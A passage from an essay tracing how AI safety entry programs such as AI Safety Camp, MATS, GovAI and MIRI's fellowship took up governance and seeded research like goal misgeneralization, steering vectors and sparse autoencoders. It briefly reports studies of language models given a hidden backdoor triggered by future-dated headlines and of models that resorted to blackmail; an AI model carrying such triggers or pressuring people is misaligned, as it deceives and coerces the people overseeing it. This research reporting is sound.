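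In 2019 another governance team at the camp turned a formal model of cooperation into software. The next year a camp team of Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They shared the full results privately with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, but did not publish them widely because they worried about bad publicity. Work like this does not appear in counts of papers, and governance researchers probably have such reasons to limit publication more often than interpretability researchers do.

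### The reading courses

By about 2021 there were many governance reading lists. A comment on *List of AI safety courses and resources*, a post by del Castillo, Leong and Woods, collects more than a dozen. They include Zwetsloot's syllabus, a list that Markus Anderljung of GovAI compiled for Oxford in spring 2020, one from Stanford's existential risk group for summer 2021, and Uuk's list of AI policy projects for economists. The commenter was surprised to find so many, but knew of no standard textbook or online course.

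Anderljung's list had nine topics with two or three readings each. A student group in Oxford worked through it in weekly calls with five regulars. One member concluded that AI governance wasn't the right career for them, and the organiser counted that as a success.

*AI Governance Course* announced a larger version in late 2021, less than a year after the pilot of Ngo's alignment curriculum. The larger version had eight weeks of readings and facilitated discussions and a four-week final project, and took two to four hours a week. The organisers wanted it to reach many people and still give them depth, accountability and information about careers. *AI Governance Course* credits governance experts at Cambridge and GovAI with helping to design the curriculum for a later version.

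Many governance newcomers therefore learned the subject from readings that GovAI's researchers had written or selected. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a personal copy of the 2023 syllabus, includes Dafoe's agenda, five years after its publication, next to an essay in favour of slowing down AI. The optional reading includes a 2023 paper on international institutions, so the course could also take up new work quickly. One of the career readings is by Clarke, whose camp team had run the survey in 2020.

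The table compares the first run of each program with its first governance content.

| Program | First run | First governance content | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's own programs | 2015 | 2026 | 11 years |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | 2018, one team | Under a year |
| GovAI fellowship | 2019 | 2019 | None |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | About 2021, one week | None |
| MATS | 2021 | 2024 | Two to three years |

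Governance appeared early wherever participants chose the topics or a syllabus writer wanted to cover the whole field. It came much later where organisers recruited mentors or staff for technical research. Governance was also small in its first years. In 2019, GovAI took about a quarter as many people as MIRI and CFAR had sought for their summer program the year before.

### MATS adds governance

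In 2024 MATS wrote that it had historically focused on technical research "to the exclusion of governance". Scholars had occasionally done work for policymakers, such as demonstrating a model's dangerous capabilities, but nobody had come to MATS specifically to study policy.

MATS said it was adding governance because it saw a growing consensus that governance could help reduce existential risk, thought the subject needed more programs with mentors, and already had the staff and experience to run one. Technical governance was closest to its existing work, but it thought it could also support more traditional policy research alongside the existing governance fellowships. It planned to have at least two technical governance mentors that summer and to decide from the results whether to continue.

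MATS reports that the cohort ended up with at least four governance mentors out of 40. None of the first 15 papers it lists from the cohort is about governance, but one would expect only one or two from a tenth of the mentors. Governance scholars may also have written reports and memos that don't appear in a list of papers.

One of those 15 papers, *RE-Bench*, shows how hard it is to separate governance from evaluations. AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to automate AI research as a warning sign, but few tests measured it. *RE-Bench* set seven machine-learning engineering tasks for AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The result matters mainly to people who decide when a safety policy should require stronger precautions, yet any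 count by method, including the one in the MATS section, puts the paper under evaluations.

MATS was evidently satisfied with the trial, as its regular tracks now include technical governance, compute governance (policy on access to computing power), and policy and strategy, alongside empirical research and theory. Three of the five tracks therefore cover governance, but that doesn't mean three-fifths of the scholars work on it, because a track can hold one stream or many. For autumn 2026 MATS also invited applications from policy professionals who write well, know how government works and have an adequate understanding of AI systems, especially those with experience of national security, US–China relations or nuclear policy. Few of them would have had much reason to apply to MATS in 2023.

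Other mentored programs offer a similar mix. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* lists three tracks, two of them in governance, including one in technical governance. SPAR's spring 2026 projects include one on national preparedness for losing control of AI, led by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research.

### MIRI teaches a new subject

MIRI shifted towards communication and governance in summer 2023, according to its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*. It then built a technical governance team, and applications for a fellowship with that team opened in December 2025 (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*).

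The fellowship paid $1,200 a week for eight weeks of full-time work. It was remote, apart from an opening week in Berkeley, when fellows chose a project from the team's list or designed one that suited the team's agenda. They spent the remaining seven weeks carrying it out.

Most of the eight example projects were about how to enforce an international halt or limit on AI development. One was to work out how inspectors could recognise AI training from a chip's physical signals, even if the operator tried to disguise it as other work. Another concerned a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a tight enough limit would stop operators from combining many small groups into one large training cluster. Other projects, such as a study of the US president's legal powers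 to halt AI development, needed no engineering.

A MIRI fellow was more likely than a GovAI researcher to start from the assumption that development has to stop and ask how anyone could verify that it had. GovAI's researchers also study how companies should make decisions about releasing models and how regulators can use their existing powers. As in its old theory program, MIRI was teaching its own agenda and hoping to recruit staff.

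Peter Barnett, who announced the fellowship with William Brewer, was apparently on the AI Safety Camp team that built the pessimistic agents in 2021. If so, he moved from reinforcement learning to governance before he taught it. Robi Rahman, another member of the MIRI team, offered a SPAR project on confidence-building measures between distrustful countries. The topic was also on MIRI's list, so newcomers could find it in two programs with mentors from the same team.

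The fellowship ran in summer 2026. *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* explains that MIRI doesn't plan another soon and is sharing its reading lists and research advice instead. It suggests that people use them for their first couple of dozen hours after an introductory course like AI Safety Fundamentals. MIRI had to teach its subject from the beginning in 2015, but by 2026 it could leave the introduction to others. It had also found that promising technical governance researchers had usually spent a lot of time on the field before joining a program.

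MIRI took on its first governance fellows about three years after it changed direction. Its turn towards software in 2017 had led to workshops within about a year, but this time it first had to recruit a team that could teach the subject.

### Governments, mentors or organisers?

The government action of 2023 and 2024 came too late to explain how governance teaching began. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes that year, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Perry and Uuk's project began five years before the summit, GovAI's fellowship four years before it, and the reading course about two years before it.

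Government actions could explain the spread of governance work after 2023. MATS made its decision within months of the summit, when governments had begun hiring people who understood AI. But MATS cited the importance of the work and the lack of mentorship, and didn't mention jobs. MIRI's shift began a few months before the summit, but after the British government had announced it. ChatGPT had by then made AI policy a public issue, and could have prompted the summit and both organizations' changes independently. The closest link between a law and a project is the 2023 AI Safety Camp team that worked on standards for the AI Act, which had not yet passed.

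Employers outside government were interested much earlier. In 2019 GovAI's affiliates included people at OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and by 2024 its former fellows had worked in government, at OpenAI and at the think tank RAND. Government institutes expanded this existing job market, which probably helps explain why the number of governance staff has grown so quickly since 2022.

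The growth in staff gave programs more potential mentors, but that wasn't enough to bring governance into them. GovAI had researchers supervising newcomers from 2019, but MATS ran five cohorts before it added governance. Governance researchers had little reason to offer to mentor in a program that described itself as technical, and few would have applied to it. For MATS, the organisers' decision to add governance seems to have mattered most. They could carry it out within a few months because other organisations had spent five years training and employing potential mentors.

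MIRI's organisers also made the choice, but they made it for the whole organisation, and the fellowship followed. At GovAI, organisers and supervisors can hardly be separated, because the researchers who founded the center also ran the fellowship and supervised the fellows. Of the three explanations, new employers are the weakest for when governance entered the programs, but they better explain how many people now want to learn it.

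## Research that began in entry programs and spread

AI Safety Camp's research on goal misgeneralization looks like the best example of program participants working something out before outsiders took it up. Governance research, by contrast, reached MATS and MIRI's programs only after other organisations had spent years developing it.

### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers had worried publicly since at least 2016 that a trained agent might skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had published a theoretical paper on the subject in 2019, and Matthew Barnett and Hubinger had proposed simple experiments, but no one had yet demonstrated the failure in a trained agent.

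Three members of the fifth camp, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, set out to produce one in 2021. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists Lauro Langosco as their outside collaborator and lists no research mentor. According to the resulting paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), Koch and Langosco had each independently thought of demonstrating the problem, and Lee Sharkey suggested the set of games they used and came up with the main experiment, in a game called CoinRun. Sharkey was on a different team, which was trying to interpret an agent that played the same game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues thank the camp's organisers for bringing them together, and Hubinger and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, for guidance.

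The team trained agents on randomly generated levels and then changed one feature of the game. CoinRun is the coin game that Ngo's course used as its example, in which the agent still ran to the end of the level after the coin had moved. Three other games gave similar results:

- In a maze, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.
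- In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. The team then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- In a third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

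Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the maze agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

Sharkey also led a closer study of the CoinRun agent. The agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The second part gave high estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although its estimates were higher in front of the wall than beyond it. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so correcting the estimates might not correct the behaviour.

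David Krueger of Cambridge joined after the first public version and proposed a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing a goal or that it is following fixed habits. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it earns a low reward and the first explanation fits its path better. In a small grid test, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that headed for the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that got stuck.

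Other researchers noticed the work quickly. Neel Nanda commented on the forum post by jbkjr (Koch) and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, praising it and asking for more experiments of the kind. Shah highlighted the post in his Alignment Newsletter. In October 2022 he and his colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) proposed a remedy, an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any information about rewards.

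The first public version of the camp paper came out 17 months before the DeepMind paper, which is more than publication delay could explain. But the two papers aren't independent, because Shah had advised the camp team and supplied the term "goal misgeneralization". Someone would probably have run such an experiment soon, since two people had the same idea separately and others had published designs. The camp's contribution was to put Koch and Langosco in touch with someone who knew which game to use.

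### Learning agents and Newcomb's problem

The first camp, on Gran Canaria in 2018, produced the other paper from the early editions that reached a leading machine-learning conference. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies agents whose environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. For example, a self-driving car that drives cautiously on a few random days will have fewer accidents, but if other drivers learn that it is always cautious, they start cutting in front of it.

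The paper takes its name from Newcomb's problem, in which you may take one or both of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

In the paper's simplified version, an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so for any fixed p, taking both is better by 5. The agent's overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 if it always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes one.

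Many standard learning algorithms estimate the value of each action and gradually favour the better one. In this problem, taking two boxes has the higher estimated value at every stage, so the algorithms move towards always taking both and end up with half the reward they could have had. Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if such an agent settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows the policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this problem.

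Some agents can't settle on a policy at all. If Death predicts which of two cities you are likely to be in and waits for you there, your best policy is to choose at random with equal chances, which is also the only ratifiable policy. But a common type of learning agent almost always takes whichever action currently looks best, so it never chooses with equal chances. In simulations of a similar problem, another type of agent, which starts out choosing at random and gradually becomes more decisive, reliably found the right mixture if it changed slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs ten times what a win earns, neither type seemed to settle, but no proof was found that they never would.

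The idea was at least partly older than the camp. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the four authors, was already writing about learning and Newcomb's problem, and published his own papers on the subject in 2018 and 2019. Earlier work had mostly considered agents that learn the value of whole policies, so the question about ordinary algorithms was newer. It isn't clear from the paper which author raised it. The team began in early 2018, released the paper in December 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS a year later.

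The paper has mostly influenced theoretical work, which another entry program seems to have continued. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the result about ratifiable policies to argue for agents that evaluate policies more directly. Its code repository's name includes "SPAR-S26" and "Stream", which suggests it came from a project in SPAR's spring 2026 round.

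Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to act when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities an agent has considered. The agent maximizes its lowest expected reward across a set of probability distributions, rather than its expected reward under a single one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020, and the SPAR participants later built a working agent for problems with a small number of possible outcomes, including versions of Newcomb's problem. This is a useful step for a mathematical agenda with few experiments, but the agent is very different from the systems that companies train.

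### Steering vectors

In a MATS survey after the winter 2023–24 cohort, one mentor named "the whole line of steering vectors" as the biggest impact of their mentoring and traced it to maze experiments in the third cohort, a year earlier. The answer is anonymous, but it fits Alex Turner, who had moved from shard theory to steering models between cohorts.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Turner's group began with one of the maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity, the mouse it controlled largely ignored the cheese. They later steered a language model in a similar way, using the difference between its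 activity on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate".

Turner came to the maze experiments from shard theory, and a mouse that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner was a natural subject for studying competing drives. The steering method seems to have come out of those experiments, and it then became his main subject. If so, work in the program changed the mentor's research, the reverse of the usual direction of influence. A count of mentors' topics would miss this, because it would show only that a mentor had changed topic and the program had followed.

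The field would have had some form of steering vectors without MATS. Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a paper on extracting them from language models in 2022, before the third cohort began. Turner's group developed a simple way to make them.

Other MATS scholars soon used steering vectors. In a project that MATS lists for summer 2024, researchers trained language models with a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the models' training cutoff. Probes of the models' internal activity could distinguish past from future events with 90% accuracy. A steering vector for the date changed how often the backdoor was triggered, so the models were probably using an internal representation of time. The project's mentors were not from Turner's group.

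### Sparse autoencoders

Sharkey's 2021 camp team also ran into the problem that sparse autoencoders later addressed. The team was trying to explain a CoinRun agent by finding what made each neuron respond, and built a simulation of the game to search for situations that activated a chosen neuron. It found that individual neurons responded to different things in different contexts and were hard to interpret. The team therefore turned to directions, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, which it expected to be more meaningful.

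A sparse autoencoder finds such directions automatically. It learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of candidate features while using only a few of them at a time. In December 2022 Sharkey, Daniel Braun (also from the camp team) and Beren Millidge published early results with the method on artificial data and a small language model. Sharkey was by then mentoring at MATS, where Hoagy Cunningham, a 2019 camp participant, took up the method with others. Their paper on language models came out in September 2023, and Anthropic's followed in October.

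A one-month gap is too short to show that MATS led Anthropic, whose researchers were working on the same problem and would have published without MATS. But MATS probably gave researchers outside Anthropic a working version of the method sooner, and it quickly became a place where newcomers improved it. Participants in Nanda's winter 2023–24 training phase studied Anthropic's paper within about three months of its release.

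Three of the summer 2024 papers show what newcomers could add to an established method:

- Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda changed how many features an autoencoder may use. An earlier type allowed the same number for every piece of text. Theirs set an average for a whole batch, so difficult passages could use more and easy ones fewer. It rebuilt the activity of two language models more accurately than the earlier type.
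- Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Sharkey treated an autoencoder as a way of compressing an explanation. On images of handwritten digits, the best compression came from features for strokes of the pen, rather than features that memorised whole digits.
- Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues made a test of autoencoder quality. In an earlier method, a person decided which features were irrelevant to a task, and the researchers switched those off. The new version used a language model in the person's place.

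The three papers gave the field better tools and ways to compare them, but none proposes a new research agenda. Mentors were senior authors on all three.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by where the idea came from and what would probably have happened without the program. The last column is a judgement, and the evidence for steering vectors depends heavily on one mentor's recollection.

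| Work | Before the program | What the program added | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Theory and proposed experiments | The team, the main experiment and the first results | Born in the program, from an older problem |
| Steering vectors | Shard theory, and a related method elsewhere | The maze experiments and a simpler method | Born in the program, though others were close |
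| Infra-Bayesian agents | A mathematical theory from 2020 | A working agent for small problems | An existing agenda, sped up |
| Sparse autoencoders | A mentor's early results | A larger study and many later improvements | A mentor's idea, sped up; the field would have had it anyway |
| Newcomb's problem | A participant's own line of research | Co-authors and a question about ordinary algorithms | Would probably have happened in some form |

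The Anthropic fellows' study of models that resorted to blackmail probably began as a mentor's idea, because the company's researchers pitch the projects. In every case, the research started from a problem that people outside the program had already considered.

These cases are also unusual. A program can lead the field on one topic while its other projects follow existing work. The first five editions of the camp had at least 24 teams, but its own list of outputs shows only two papers from those teams at leading machine-learning conferences. The other teams mostly produced software, forum posts and workshop papers, some of which may have mattered without attracting attention.

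### What mentors thought they gained

The main evidence against a large effect on research is the winter 2023–24 survey, in which far fewer mentors than expected said MATS had advanced their agenda. A program speeds up an agenda only if the scholars' work is worth more than the work their mentor gave up to supervise them.

Some mentors thought MATS had led to research that would not have happened otherwise. One said this of a project on benchmarks for interpretability. Others thought the program mattered mainly for its effect on people. One expected to take on more students afterwards, three to six months sooner than without MATS, and considered the research itself less important. Another guessed that the program would have had two fewer places without their stream, but added that at least one of the scholars had an offer from another mentor.

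However, the survey may have come too early to measure research influence. Mentors answered around the end of a ten-week program, when few projects had become papers. The mentor who credited MATS with steering vectors was looking back a year, and the camp's paper on Newcomb's problem took almost four years to reach a conference. Surveying the same mentors two years later might have found more successes, but it would also have relied more on memory.

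### Influence through people

Several people from AI Safety Camp later taught in other programs. At least four of the 23 MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 had been on camp teams: Oesterheld in the first edition, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Lindner in the second, and Sharkey in the fifth. Callum McDougall, who designed ARENA's curriculum, was on a 2022 camp team that studied why networks develop separate modules.

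Beth Barnes mentored another 2022 team, which included Marius Hobbhahn. Barnes went on to run METR and Hobbhahn to run Apollo Research, two of the three main evaluation organisations. The camp did not produce the evaluation agenda, however. The team's project was called a pipeline for measuring misalignment, but it published a survey of people's views on ways to resolve moral disagreements.

Such lists make programs look more influential than they are, because they leave out everyone who attended and did something else. Some of the people listed were also already researchers. Oesterheld, for example, would very likely have become a mentor without spending a few days on Gran Canaria.

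Of the alumni who answered a MATS survey, 49% were working on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% may overstate the share among all alumni, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer. Suppose half of the alumni answered. The true share would be 39% if everyone else had left the field, and 78% if everyone else were like those who answered. The real figure is probably in between.

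The survey also can't show how many of them MATS brought into the field. At the start of the winter 2023–24 cohort, 24% of scholars said that without MATS they would most likely have done independent alignment research with no mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. Scholars could choose more than one answer, so up to 37% would have done alignment research that winter anyway. The share who would have worked alone is close to the share of alumni who now do, so the 29% may partly be people MATS trained but did not recruit.

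Independent work also depends on grants. Forty-two of that cohort's scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, and 30 received money. More of the cohort saw funding as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the beginning. Mentors thought 9 of the 56 scholars they assessed could found a safety organisation within a year. At least one scholar from the next cohort did, co-founding Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

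### Can one program change the field's balance?

MATS worried about steering the field, and a rough calculation suggests how large its effect could be. The program had 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, about one for every eight of the roughly 500 technical researchers it thought were in the field. Suppose a fifth of those researchers worked on interpretability, and 52% of the scholars did, the same as interpretability's share of their talks. If 78% of the scholars stayed in the field and kept their topics, one cohort would raise interpretability's share of the field from 20% to about 23%. Four similar cohorts, or two years of the program, would raise it to about 29%.

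These figures are close to an upper limit. They assume that nobody else joined the field, that none of the scholars would have joined without MATS, and that the alumni survey was accurate. Scholars also change topics when they take jobs, depending partly on which vacancies employers have. Interpretability had 20% of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount, so there is no obvious sign that MATS had changed the field's mix of topics. But there is no comparable figure for 2023, and MATS had started to reduce interpretability's share in the meantime.

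Counting safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences also makes the field look larger, and MATS had only 2% of those papers. University researchers who publish on robustness or interpretability usually have no connection to an entry program, so MATS could noticeably change the balance among specialist safety organisations while barely affecting the much larger group at universities.

Entry programs may have the greatest effect on small agendas. The 2025 headcount lists only 11 people working on control and 8 on agent foundations, though it probably misses some. MATS planned to take 120 scholars in summer 2026. If ten of them worked on control and stayed in it, they would nearly double the control count, whereas ten more interpretability researchers would increase that field's count by less than a tenth. One or two mentors who recruit well can therefore change the size of a small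 agenda within a year, even if its ideas all came from elsewhere.
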